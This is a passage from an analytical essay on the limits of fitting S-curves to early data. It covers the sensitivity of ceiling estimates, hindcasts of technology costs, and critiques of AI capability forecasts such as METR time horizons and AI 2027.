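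- the leading systems differ by less than repeated runs of a single system do;
- most of the remaining failures come from faulty tasks;
- the upper end of the uncertainty interval shoots up with each new system;
- removing a handful of tasks changes which system comes first.

At the other extreme, a test is still too hard to be useful if every system scores zero or no better than guessing. In either case, the forecaster needs tasks of a different difficulty, and should run some of the same systems on both the old and new tasks so that the results can be put on the same scale.

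## Fitting the curve, and what early data cannot show

With a suitable measure and a few years of readings, a forecaster can fit an S-curve in seconds. The software returns a growth rate, an inflection point and a ceiling, often to several decimal places. While the skill is still early in its rise, only the growth rate deserves much trust.

### How a program fits a logistic curve

The program looks for the growth rate k, ceiling L and inflection point t₀ that bring the curve as close as possible to the readings. The standard method, least squares, works like this:

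1. Start with a guess at the three numbers.
2. Calculate the level that this curve predicts for the date of each reading.
3. Subtract each prediction from the reading, square the difference and add up the squares.
4. Adjust the three numbers and repeat, until no adjustment makes the total any smaller.
5. To estimate the uncertainty, generate several hundred artificial sets of readings from the fitted curve, with random errors of a realistic size, and fit each set in turn. The spread of the answers gives a range for each of the three numbers.

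A forecaster must first decide whether to fit the curve to individual measurements or to their running total. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, fitted one curve to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and another to its cumulative revenue, and the two forecasts differed dramatically. A running total makes sense for sales of a product whose market will eventually fill up, but a skill is a level that doesn't add up over time, so the individual measurements are the right data to fit.

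The forecaster also decides how much weight to give each reading. Modis gives less weight to uncertain readings, but the size of the uncertainty is usually a rough guess. When Modis returned after ten years to a curve of AIDS victims in the United States, some of the old figures had changed by up to 80%.

Fitting a curve to time horizons by minimizing squared errors in minutes gives the newest systems nearly all the influence. A 25% miss on GPT-4's 4 minutes is one minute and adds 1 to the total, while a 25% miss on two hours is 30 minutes and adds 900. Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve this way, and its inflection point fell about five months before the release of the newest model in their data. METR's researchers had fitted an S-curve to earlier data and found an inflection point far in the future. The average squared error was 27 for Ge and colleagues' S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential.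 The comparison is unfair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge, because METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the time horizons, where a 25% miss counts the same at 4 minutes as at two hours.

### Three readings and a small error

A logistic curve has three unknowns, so three exact readings are enough to determine it. If the readings are equally spaced and u₀, u₁ and u₂ stand for 1 divided by each of them, the ceiling is:

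L = (u₀ + u₂ − 2u₁) / (u₀u₂ − u₁²)

Take a curve that starts at 1 and has a growth rate of 1 a year and a ceiling of 100. It stands at 2.672 after one year and 6.945 after two, and the formula correctly gives a ceiling of 100. But a small error in the last reading changes the answer completely:

| Error in the last reading | Calculated ceiling |
|---|---|
| 5% too low | 35 |
| None | 100 |
| 2% too high | 347 |
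| 3% too high | None, because the readings rise faster than an exponential |

The formula is so sensitive because a change in the ceiling, L, can offset a change in the inflection point, t₀. Early in the rise, the logistic curve is almost the same as the exponential Le^(−kt₀) × e^(kt). The early readings determine k and the product Le^(−kt₀), but they hardly constrain L and t₀ separately. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point 0.69/k years later leaves the product unchanged, so the early part of the curve barely changes.

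Sandberg and colleagues mapped the fitting error for different combinations of ceiling and inflection point on a slightly noisy S-curve. At first, a vast range of combinations fitted about equally well. More readings reduced the range to a narrow band, and one combination stood out only after still more readings.

A forecaster can test whether a data set constrains the ceiling by fixing it at two, ten and a hundred times the current level, and refitting the growth rate and inflection point each time. If the total error hardly changes across the three fits, the data contain almost no information about the ceiling, whatever value the software originally reported.

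### Two ceilings, with professionals in between

Suppose machines' scores on two skills start at 1 and grow at a rate of 1 a year, with a ceiling of 100 on one skill and 1,000 on the other. Professionals score 150 on each. Machines pass them after 5.2 years on the skill with the higher ceiling, but never on the other.

A forecaster takes a reading at the start and one at the end of each year, each with a measurement error of about 10%. The table gives the typical likelihood ratio in favour of the true ceiling over the false one:

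| Years | Level, ceiling 100 | Level, ceiling 1,000 | Likelihood ratio, start and growth rate known | Likelihood ratio, both estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 16.9 | 19.7 | 4 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 35.5 | 51.8 | 4,800 | 2.5 or 7, depending on which ceiling is true |
| 5 | 60 | 129 | Overwhelming | 180 or more |

When the start and growth rate are known, the calculation divides the gap between the curves by the measurement error for each reading, then squares and halves the result. After three years the gap is about 16% on a logarithmic scale, or 1.6 times the error, so the result is 1.2. The earlier readings add a little under 0.2, for a total of 1.4, and e^1.4 is about 4.

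A likelihood ratio of 4 would raise a forecaster's probability from 50% to 80%. That is useful, but random errors would make the readings after three years favour the wrong ceiling about one time in five.

Real forecasters don't know the true starting level or growth rate either, and have to estimate them from the same readings. With a slightly faster growth rate, the curve with the lower ceiling can closely match the one with the higher ceiling. After three years the typical likelihood ratio is only about 1.1, so the readings hardly favour either ceiling. Yet machines would overtake professionals at one of the two skills only two years later.

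The evidence becomes strong in years four and five because the lower curve reaches its inflection point after 4.6 years. Even so, this is an easy test, because the forecaster only has to choose between two ceilings that differ by a factor of ten. The forecaster would need readings from much later in the rise to tell a ceiling of 140, below the professionals' level, from one of 160, above it.

More frequent readings would help if their errors were independent. But a faulty answer key or a poor estimate of how long people need for a task affects one reading after another in the same way, and averaging doesn't remove the resulting error.

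### When even perfect data are not enough

With exact measurements, the two logistic curves would be distinguishable from the start, because their damping begins immediately, if faintly. But not every S-curve has early damping. Sandberg and colleagues give an example in which the damping factor is:

min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

The damping factor is the smaller of 1 and 2 − 2y/L. When y is below half the ceiling L, 2 − 2y/L is greater than 1, so the factor is 1 and growth is purely exponential. Above half the ceiling, the factor falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the ceiling.

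With the same start, growth rate and ceilings as before, the levels are:

| Year | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| 4 | 54.4 | 54.6 |
| 5 | 89.8 | 148.4 |

The two curves are identical until they reach 50, shortly before the end of year four. Until then the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, no matter how many readings the forecaster takes or how accurate they are. The ceiling is therefore not identifiable from data below the halfway point, meaning that such data could not determine it even in principle. The inflection point is not identifiable from these data either, because growth keeps speeding up until damping begins, which is the inflection point itself.

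Few real processes have such a sharp corner, but Sandberg and colleagues regard such functions as crude approximations to many real cases. Sales of a new product may be one example. The first buyers are enthusiasts, and if the general public behaves differently, early sales do not show how many other people will buy. Machine skill could follow the same pattern if developers relied on a stock of training data that did not limit progress until it began to run out.

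Sandberg and colleagues also simulated an infection in a population split into two groups, one with 10% of the people and the other with 90%. In one version, 80% of the larger group were immune. In the other, none of them were immune, but they took ten days to become infectious instead of one. The case counts matched for about 18 days and then diverged sharply. Any forecast based only on those early counts should have been the same for both outbreaks.

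A forecaster who assumes that the curve is logistic can get a definite answer, because the logistic equation ties late damping to early damping. The answer then depends on that assumption, and the resulting certainty is, as Sandberg and colleagues put it, spurious.

### What happens in simulations

Simulations can test a fit against a known ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues simulated a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, a growth rate of 1 and its inflection point at time 0. They took five readings, at times −5 to −1, and added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. They then estimated the ceiling by Bayesian updating, which starts with a range of possible values and shifts probability towards those that fit the readings better. They repeated the experiment 500 times.

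Over 500 runs, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that knowing more about the process helps, but they warn that the estimate from any single run is far more uncertain than these averages.

The estimate of 1.04 is also unimpressive because the method would have given the true ceiling, 1, without any data. It started by treating every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely, and the average of that range is 1. The readings could not have contributed much, since the true levels at the first three times were 0.007, 0.018 and 0.047, all smaller than the typical error.

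*Forecasting s-curves is hard* (Constance Crozier, 2020) uses a different set-up, shown in an animation that became popular during the COVID-19 pandemic. Crozier drew noisy points from an S-curve and refitted the curve by least squares as each new point arrived. The early fits were very bad, as expected. More surprisingly, the fit was still wrong in the nearly straight middle of the curve, even with more than 40 points. It settled on the right curve only once the data started to level off.

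The software may not return an answer. In *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (2025), John D. Cook generated 16 points at random times on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, again with errors of 0.05. A standard fitting program failed to converge when the points stopped well before the inflection point, and also when they ran up to it. When the points extended to 88% of the ceiling, the estimated ceilings in his simulations ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. When they extended to 95%, the range was 0.90 to 1.18.

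Adding more points to the early part of the curve did not make the program converge. A reader of Cook's post tried 10,000 early points with a Bayesian method, which always returns an answer. It put the growth rate between 0.91 and 1.01 with 90% probability, but left the ceiling and inflection point poorly determined.

Simulated epidemics show the same delay. In *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) fitted a generalised logistic curve to longer and longer stretches of simulated data, with a final total of 20,000 cases and 500 repetitions for each stretch. The final total was the hardest quantity to estimate. Its uncertainty dropped sharply once the data extended past the peak in new cases, which is the inflection point of the running total. In the noisier simulations, adding data sometimes increased the uncertainty for a while as the epidemic began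 to slow.

A narrow range isn't proof of a good estimate either. In the same study, even the growth rate of a simple exponential sometimes fell outside its 95% range, more often when the data were short or noisy.

### Why the bend seems to be happening now

Early fits also tend to place the inflection point too soon. Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated outbreak at successive dates. Until the real inflection point arrived, the estimated one stayed close to the date of the forecast, so each new forecast implied that growth was about to slow.

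A logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling, so an inflection point near today implies a ceiling of about twice the current level. Sandberg and colleagues found that early estimates of the ceiling drift towards that value. Modis, after at least 15,000 fits, reports the same tendency and says that every fitting program is biased towards a low ceiling, especially when the data are uncertain.

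The three-reading example suggests part of the reason. The formula gave a believable ceiling of 35 when the last reading was 5% too low, but no ceiling when it was 3% too high. If forecasters discard fits that fail and report the rest, low ceilings will be overrepresented even when the errors are balanced.

This bias can reverse a forecast of parity. Suppose professionals score 100 on some skill and a machine scores 40. A fit that puts the ceiling at twice the current level gives 80, so the forecaster concludes that machines will never catch up. Later, with the underlying process unchanged, the machine reaches 60. The same method now gives a ceiling of 120, and the forecaster concludes that machines will soon overtake professionals.

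The June 2025 inflection point that Ge and colleagues found looks like an example of this bias, because METR's chart, reproduced in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, still showed exponential growth up to May 2026.

Modis tries to correct for the bias by fitting the same data several times with different weights and keeping the highest ceiling, which usually comes from giving recent readings more weight. Favouring recent readings doesn't always work. Ge and colleagues squared differences in minutes, which also favours them, and their fit still put the inflection point in the past. Even with the correction, Modis's forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later.

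Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound. They make an exception for processes in which damping starts strong and then weakens, because the estimate is then more likely to be an upper bound. The advice is sensible, but with a lower bound of 80, we still can't tell whether the ceiling is above or below the professional level of 100.

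### Choosing among S-shapes

The rule that growth peaks at half the ceiling holds for the logistic curve but not for S-curves in general. A study of tumour growth, *A closer look at parameter identifiability* (2023), uses a family of curves, known as Richards curves, that includes several common shapes. Their damping factor is:

1 − (y/L)^α

When α is 1, this is the logistic curve. As α approaches 0 (with the growth rate rescaled so that growth doesn't vanish), the curve becomes the Gompertz curve, which approaches its ceiling slowly. When α is very large, the curve grows exponentially until it hits the ceiling and stops.

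The choice matters even if a forecaster somehow knows that growth is peaking today. Suppose it is peaking at a level of 40, with professionals at 100:

| α | Shape | Inflection point, as a share of the ceiling | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Gompertz | 37% | 109 |
| 1 | Logistic | 50% | 80 |
| 5 | Late damping | 70% | 57 |
| Very large | Exponential with an abrupt stop | 100% | 40 |

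Only on the Gompertz curve does the machine overtake professionals.

The Gompertz curve is also unusual in that its percentage growth rate falls from the start, by the same amount each time the level doubles. Early readings therefore contain more information about a Gompertz ceiling than about a logistic one. But a forecaster can use that information only if they already know that the process follows a Gompertz curve.

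Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, used simulated data to test whether forecasters can choose a curve by trying many and keeping the one that fits best. They collected 29 models from the literature and sorted them into three classes by when the inflection point comes. They found it easier to identify a class of possible models than the best single one. They conclude, in a passage quoted by Sandberg and colleagues, that "measures of fit alone give inadequate guidance for model identification". Averaging the forecasts of several models looked promising and tended to beat the individual models.

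More flexible curves don't solve the problem either. Meade and Islam's earlier *Forecasting with growth curves* (1995) compared 17 models on 25 records of telephone ownership from 15 countries, fitting each model to 20 years of data and forecasting the next 10 or 11. The simple logistic, a variant called the local logistic and the Gompertz did significantly better than more elaborate models such as the extended logistic. An extra parameter makes it easier to fit past data, but early data do little to determine its value. Sandberg and colleagues refer readers to Peg Young's 1993 competition between growth curves for help matching a shape to their data.

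AI forecasters face the same choice. When Ge and colleagues fitted separate curves to base models and reasoning, the inflection points fell in November 2024 and June 2026. The second date is a year later than the inflection point of their single curve.

A forecaster who fits several reasonable curve shapes and reports the full range of dates at least avoids presenting the choice of shape as a finding. Averaging is less helpful for the ceiling. If one model puts the ceiling at 80 and another at 109, the average of 94.5 obscures the fact that only the second predicts machines will pass 100.

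### How much of the curve is enough?

Published rules for when to trust a fit range from a third of the ceiling to 95% of it.

The most lenient rule comes from an early study of COVID-19, which suggested that predictions become reliable once the level passes a third of the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues are unconvinced because the study greatly underestimated the final totals. They would consider the rule only where independent evidence establishes the ceiling.

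*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) gives tables of the uncertainty in each parameter, based on how much of the curve the data cover and how precise the readings are. Modis and Alain Debecker compiled the tables from some 35,000 fits to simulated data. As a rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half of the curve and each reading is accurate to better than 10%, the fitted ceiling will be within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence. Modis's 2007 article gives the confidence as 95%, but the 90% figure comes from the original study.

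The tables may give forecasters false reassurance. Forecasters need to know the ceiling to tell whether their data cover half of the curve, and if they use the fitted ceiling, the bias described above makes almost any early fit seem to reach the halfway point. The tables also assume that the process is logistic. Finally, a 20% margin is wide when the human level is close to the ceiling, because an estimate of 100 could mean anything from about 80 to 120.

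Studies of real outbreaks suggest waiting until after the inflection point before relying on a fitted curve. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of Zika in Brazil, found that estimates of the final number of cases stabilized once the data extended slightly past the inflection point. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak*, which studied severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) in Toronto, found that turning points could be detected only five to ten days after they happened.

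The Toronto estimates show how much a forecast can change just after the inflection point, which for the second wave was 24 May. With data up to 25 May, the estimated final size of the wave was 223 cases, with a range of 200 to 247. Four days later the estimate was 271. By 6 June it had settled at 249, just outside the first range.

The strictest rule comes from drug research. *Why is forecasting s-curves hard?* (2020) reports that people who model the response to a drug want data covering at least 95% of its maximum effect. They can usually get this data by giving a higher dose, but forecasters can't collect data from future years.

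These rules differ partly because they serve different purposes. A 20% error in the total may be acceptable for planning hospital beds, but not for measuring a drug's maximum effect. For a forecast of parity, the margin of error has to be smaller than the gap between the ceiling and the human level, so the acceptable percentage depends on the skill.

### When a fit does help

Modis defends the method by arguing that growth under competition for a limited resource follows a natural law, and that niches in nature don't stay half filled. A forecaster should therefore be able to say what is growing and what limited resource it competes for, which is a useful requirement. But even if the niche is certain to fill, the forecaster still has to find out how big it is.

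Fitting is much easier when the ceiling is known from something other than the curve. If a score y follows a logistic curve with a known ceiling L, ln(y/(L − y)) rises in a straight line over time, and only the line's slope and position remain to be estimated. Suppose a test score goes from 10% to 20% in a year. With a ceiling of 100%, it reaches 80% about 3.4 years later. If faulty questions limit scores to 85%, it takes about 4.7 years. The remaining risk is that the curve isn't logistic, and its later part may then not mirror the earlier part.

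Knowing the mechanism can help in the same way. In the simplest model of an epidemic, new infections start to decline once a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the population has been infected, where R₀ is the number of people each infected person would infect if nobody were immune. That share is half for an R₀ of 2 and two thirds for an R₀ of 3. But R₀ is uncertain early in a new epidemic, and real populations don't mix as evenly as the model assumes.

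Partial knowledge of the mechanism also helps. The Zika researchers knew that mosquitoes become scarce in Brazil from May, so the inflection point would probably come before then. When they fixed the inflection point near its true date, their estimates of the final total came close to those from the full data.

Without a known ceiling or mechanism, the forecaster has to wait for data from well past the inflection point. Sandberg and colleagues describe a study of a growth model in which early data were sensitive to the growth rate but largely insensitive to the ceiling, and this pattern reversed after the inflection point. By then, machines may already have reached parity. In the example with professionals at 150, the skill with a ceiling of 1,000 overtakes them after 5.2 years and reaches its inflection point after 6.9 years.

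## How past curve forecasts turned out

Before a curve reaches its inflection point, a forecaster can still check a method by trying it on other curves whose later part is already known. This is called a hindcast. The forecaster picks a past date, gives the method only the data available then, records the forecast and compares it with what happened next. A hindcast tests whether the method can predict, while a close fit to old data shows only that the curve is flexible enough to follow them.

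### Running a hindcast

1. Fix the method in advance, including the shape of the curve and the number of past readings it uses. Anyone who adjusts these after seeing the results has let the hidden data back in.
2. Choose a start date and remove everything later. Use the figures as people published them at the time, because later revisions contain knowledge that nobody had.
3. Forecast one year ahead, two years ahead and so on, as far as the record goes.
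4. Move the start date forward by a year and repeat.
5. Record each error as a ratio, with its direction. Errors that mostly point the same way reveal a bias.
6. Run a crude rival, such as "last year's growth continues", from the same dates. A sophisticated method that can't beat it isn't worth the trouble.

A hindcast, which tests a forecasting method on past data, needs many technologies to be convincing. One technology provides little evidence, even if the test makes forecasts from many start dates. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 and one made in 1991 for 2001 span nine of the same years, so if one is wrong, the other probably is too.

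### What happened to 53 technologies

Nagy and colleagues ran such a test in 2013 on the costs of 62 technologies. They compared six formulas, none of which levels off. These included a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, and Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their finding that Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind, and that the square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 2.5% a year. Because the square root grows steadily, the error itself grows faster the further ahead one forecasts.

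Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the Moore version on 53 technologies, including transistors and beer. They averaged the five most recent yearly changes in the logarithm of a technology's cost, then projected the latest cost forward at that average rate. Repeating this from every possible year gave 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for 20 years ahead or less.

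They also derived how large the errors should be. If yearly changes vary randomly around a steady trend, the typical error on a logarithmic scale is:

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

K is the usual size of a year's random shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past changes used to estimate the trend. The term τ is there because shocks accumulate, and τ²/m because the estimated trend is itself a little wrong, which matters more with distance. For transistors, whose cost fell by about 40% a year, K was 0.24. The formula then gives these typical errors, as the factor by which a forecast cost would be too high or too low:

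| Years ahead | Trend from 5 yearly changes | Trend from 20 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 11 | 4.6 |

Transistor costs fell about 150-fold in a typical decade, so a factor of 3.7 amounts to 2.6 years of progress, which is the more useful number for someone forecasting a date. Other fast-improving technologies were noisier. Farmer and Lafond found that K was usually around three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement, so a forecast of a date ten years away would typically miss by about four years.

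Real errors were larger than this simple version implies, because a good or bad year tended to affect the next. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for that, the errors of very different technologies followed roughly the same distribution. They could then attach probabilities to forecasts, such as a chance of about 5% that solar modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. By comparison, expert forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

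The hindcast somewhat overstates how well trends predict. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement over their whole record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster partway through those records would not have known which technologies to drop. Unlike test scores, costs also have no 100% limit. I think the results are good support for extending a trend in an unbounded quantity over a few years, with wide error bars, but no support for extending a trend in a percentage.

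Agreement between two trend methods adds little confidence in a forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared Moore's and Wright's laws again and found that Wright's performed only slightly better. When one law's forecast was too high, the other's usually was too, by a similar amount.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests a default for estimating when a trend will end if you know nothing about its cause. This default, called Lindy's law, is to expect a process to last about as long again as it has lasted already. If it has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within the next t years is t/(T + t). If the rise of AI began in 2019, it has lasted seven years and has a 22% chance of ending within the next two. But the estimate depends heavily on the start date. Time horizons have been growing faster since 2024, and if we apply the rule to that faster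 trend, T is about two and the chance that it ends within two years is about 50%.

### Levelling off, called too early

In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, forecast American oil production with a bell-shaped curve for yearly output, which makes the running total an S-curve. The S-curve's ceiling was the total amount of oil that companies would ever extract, and Hubbert took it from geologists' estimates rather than estimating it from the curve. He predicted that output would peak around 1965 if that total was 150 billion barrels, and around 1970 if it was 200 billion. Output peaked in 1970, which made the forecast famous.

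Production then fell for most of four decades, until companies learned to extract oil from shale at a profit. Output passed the 1970 peak in 2018 and by 2023 was about a third above it. Hubbert's forecast for the whole world was less accurate. It had output peaking around 2000 at 12.5 billion barrels a year, but actual output that year was about twice as high and still growing. Later forecasters kept announcing the peak. Kenneth Deffeyes, another geologist, put it on Thanksgiving Day 2005. As with propeller aircraft, the limit was real, but it applied to one method of production.

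The first S-curve forecasts for COVID-19 failed within weeks. In April 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington was fitting S-curves to total American deaths, because it trusted death counts more than case counts. The curve was symmetrical, so daily deaths were forecast to fall as fast as they had risen. On 8 April the institute forecast about 60,000 deaths by 4 August, with an upper bound of about 127,000. The country passed 60,000 deaths on 29 April and had about 156,000 by 4 August. Confirmed cases also kept rising, from about one million at the end of April to more than four and a half million three months later. The symmetrical shape suited places where strict lockdowns had ended an outbreak, but much of the United States was reopening.

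Forecasters can repeat the same mistake for decades. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* collects United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates. In edition after edition, the projected decline slows from the date of publication, while the actual rate keeps falling as before. Official projections of solar power have a similar history.

### Trends extended too far

In December 2000 Intel announced that within five to ten years it would be able to build processors with more than 400 million transistors, running at 10 gigahertz. Both figures continued trends that had held for decades, and nothing in the speed curve up to then set it apart from the transistor curve. Intel's processors passed 400 million transistors on time, but their clock speed stalled at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004 because faster chips produced more heat than anyone could cheaply remove. Desktop processors still reach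 only about 6 gigahertz.

AI forecasters have also overshot. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), it reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. Respondents to a separate survey expected 88% by the end of the year, and the outcome was 81%. Extending a trend is least safe when scores are close to the top of a test.

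Counting such stories can't show which kind of error is more common, because people collect them to make a point. A list of plateaus forecast too early leaves out the plateaus that arrived when forecast.

### The S-curve that put the peak in June 2025

The dispute over time horizons offers a rare test of an S-curve against an exponential on the same data, with both forecasts recorded before the outcome. METR's researchers had projected that time horizons would keep doubling every seven months. In February 2026 Ge and colleagues replied that a plateau had just as much support. They said their aim was "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", and they did not offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

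The simplest forecasting model was the single logistic curve with its inflection point on 6 June 2025. It was fitted to the time horizons themselves instead of their logarithms, so the fit depended almost entirely on the few newest AI models.

The second model, the product of S-curves for base ability and reasoning, has more of an argument behind it. Its formula is:

time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

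Here γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. Ge and colleagues argue that gains from larger base models were already fading when OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. The contribution from reasoning then grew quickly, as it tends to with new techniques, and kept the total rising. With the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026, the combined path stayed close to METR's until about 3 July 2026, then flattened.

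Ge and colleagues tried the same structure with exponential parts. Its average squared error was 2,875, against 204 with S-shaped parts, and they took this as support for the S-shape. I don't think it is, because the exponential version could have done far better. With γ₂ close to zero, it becomes METR's own curve, which had an error of only 340. It did badly because the program fitted the two-part models to success and failure on individual tasks, and Ge and colleagues then scored them on something else. They do warn that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

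They also wrote that later data should decide between the models. The best systems of June 2025 had time horizons of around two hours, so the single S-curve, with its inflection point in that month, implies a ceiling of about four. The table compares that with two exponentials, both starting from 110 minutes in April 2025:

| | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Under 4 hours | About 4 hours |
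| Doubling every 7 months | 5 hours | 12 hours |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 13 hours | 79 hours |
| METR's measurement | About 12 hours | Up to 27 hours, on new tasks |

The single S-curve was wrong almost from the start. The newest model in its data came out on 19 November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 followed within days, and by mid-January, three weeks before the paper appeared, METR had measured its time horizon at about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours. Even the low end of METR's uncertainty range for that model, 5.3 hours, is above the curve's implied ceiling. METR's expanded task set had raised some estimates, but not by enough to explain the difference.

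The two-part model deserves a milder verdict. METR's seven-month trend was at about 8 hours in July 2026. Reasoning was then near its inflection point in the model, so it could roughly double the total again before levelling off, which implies a ceiling of around 16 hours. A measurement of 27 hours is higher, but it comes from different tasks, and time horizons can easily be off by a factor of two. The growth rate is stronger evidence against the model. In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with no sign of the projected flattening. But a doubling time is an average over many months, so a slowdown that began in July would change it only slightly.

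Ge and colleagues expected a plateau only if nobody made another breakthrough as large as reasoning. That condition is reasonable, but continued growth can't refute their model unless someone says beforehand what would count as a breakthrough.

The paper's warning about fragile forecasts has held up better than its curves. By early 2026, anyone who had planned around the seven-month doubling was badly wrong, but because progress had been faster than that, not slower as the paper suggested. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that doublings had been taking about 3.5 months since 2024, or a tenfold rise each year. It predicted a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once training for reasoning took up a large share of computing budgets, but the slowdown had not begun by November.

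Switching to the faster trend was also risky. On 14 January 2026, Cotra used the long-run trend, with a small upward adjustment, to forecast a time horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. After the result for Claude Opus 4.6 arrived a month later, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast and far below the revised one.

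That comparison is imperfect because Cotra was guessing about tasks like METR's old ones, while METR took the November measurement on new, harder tasks. At the November doubling time, 12 hours grows to nearly 70 after nine months, and 5.3 hours, the bottom of the range, grows to 30. So either Claude Opus 4.6 was less capable than its central estimate suggested, or an hour on the new tasks is harder than an hour on the old ones. Either way, a single noisy reading from a test with almost no hard tasks left justified less of a revision than it seemed to.

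### Superhuman coders in 2027

*AI 2027* projected faster progress than an exponential would. In its scenario, AI companies develop a superhuman coder in March 2027, an AI that can do an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. None of its authors considered 2027 the median year, but they presented it as plausible and published a model to support it. Scott Alexander, one of those authors, later mocked predictions that progress would soon level off in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, so he wrote that essay as a participant in the dispute.

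The model started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to steady doubling and about 40% to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They differed widely on the time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Nikola Jurkovic said a month and a half of human work, and Eli Lifland said ten years.

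titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out what the second curve implies. The doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.6 and so on, and the sum of that endless series is finite:

4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

After 45 months the time horizon is infinite, whatever it was at the start. Had it begun at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, it would still have passed ten years of work before the 45 months were up. The choice of shape also swamps the disagreement over the target, as a short calculation shows. It leaves out the model's further allowance for AI speeding up AI research:

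| Shape of the curve | Months to 1.5 months of work | Months to 10 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 29 | 37 |
| Steady doubling every 4.5 months | 45 | 73 |
| Steady doubling every 7 months | 70 | 114 |

The two targets differ by a factor of about 80. That difference adds eight months on the superexponential curve and more than two years with steady doubling. The 10% was a guess, and the original model included no uncertainty about it.

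titotal, a computational physicist, also drew six curves that someone could defend as fitting METR's data. Their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from the middle of 2026 to 2035, and one of them, a logistic curve that stopped at ten hours, never got there. titotal endorsed none of the six.

The forecasters replied that they preferred their other model, which began with a logistic curve fitted to RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks from METR. They had assumed a ceiling of 2.0 for the curve, compared with an estimated 1.5 for the best human, and reported that moving it between 1.75 and 2.25 changed little. titotal pointed out that every value in that range is above the human level, and that a ceiling of 1.4 would have meant machines never reached the human level. When titotal let a program choose the ceiling, the fitted curve had almost levelled off already. The simulation used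 dates the forecasters had entered themselves, not the fitted curve, though Lifland told titotal that the curve had "informed" those dates.

Much of this criticism has held up. In June 2025, Lifland released a revised model that treated the 10% as uncertain and put the median date about two years later. titotal had also objected that a widely shared graph of the forecast did not come from the model, and the AI Futures Project now describes that graph as erroneous. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had accepted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that disagreement over the superexponential shape "can lead to vastly different predictions". They added methods that depend less on that shape, such as extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers.

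The forecast has done better than its justification. At the end of 2025, METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path in the model, but 0.66 times the pace of the erroneous graph. The AI Futures Project estimated that, across all its measures, real progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario. In August 2026, its estimate was 70% to 90%.

However, a good first year is weak evidence for the superexponential shape. After 12 months, the curve with shrinking doubling times is only about 20% above the one with a steady 4.5-month doubling time, which is well within METR's measurement error. After 29 months, the gap is elevenfold. The first year's data supported the fast start that both curves share, but could not show whether the doubling time was shrinking.

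The forecasters' own dates moved later during 2025 and have since moved earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, a related milestone, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, largely because time horizons were growing faster than expected. In August his median was November 2027, and Lifland's was January 2030. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) said that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. The main reason was a new METR estimate of how much AI was already speeding up AI research. The chance of a speed-up that large was less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of their August model.

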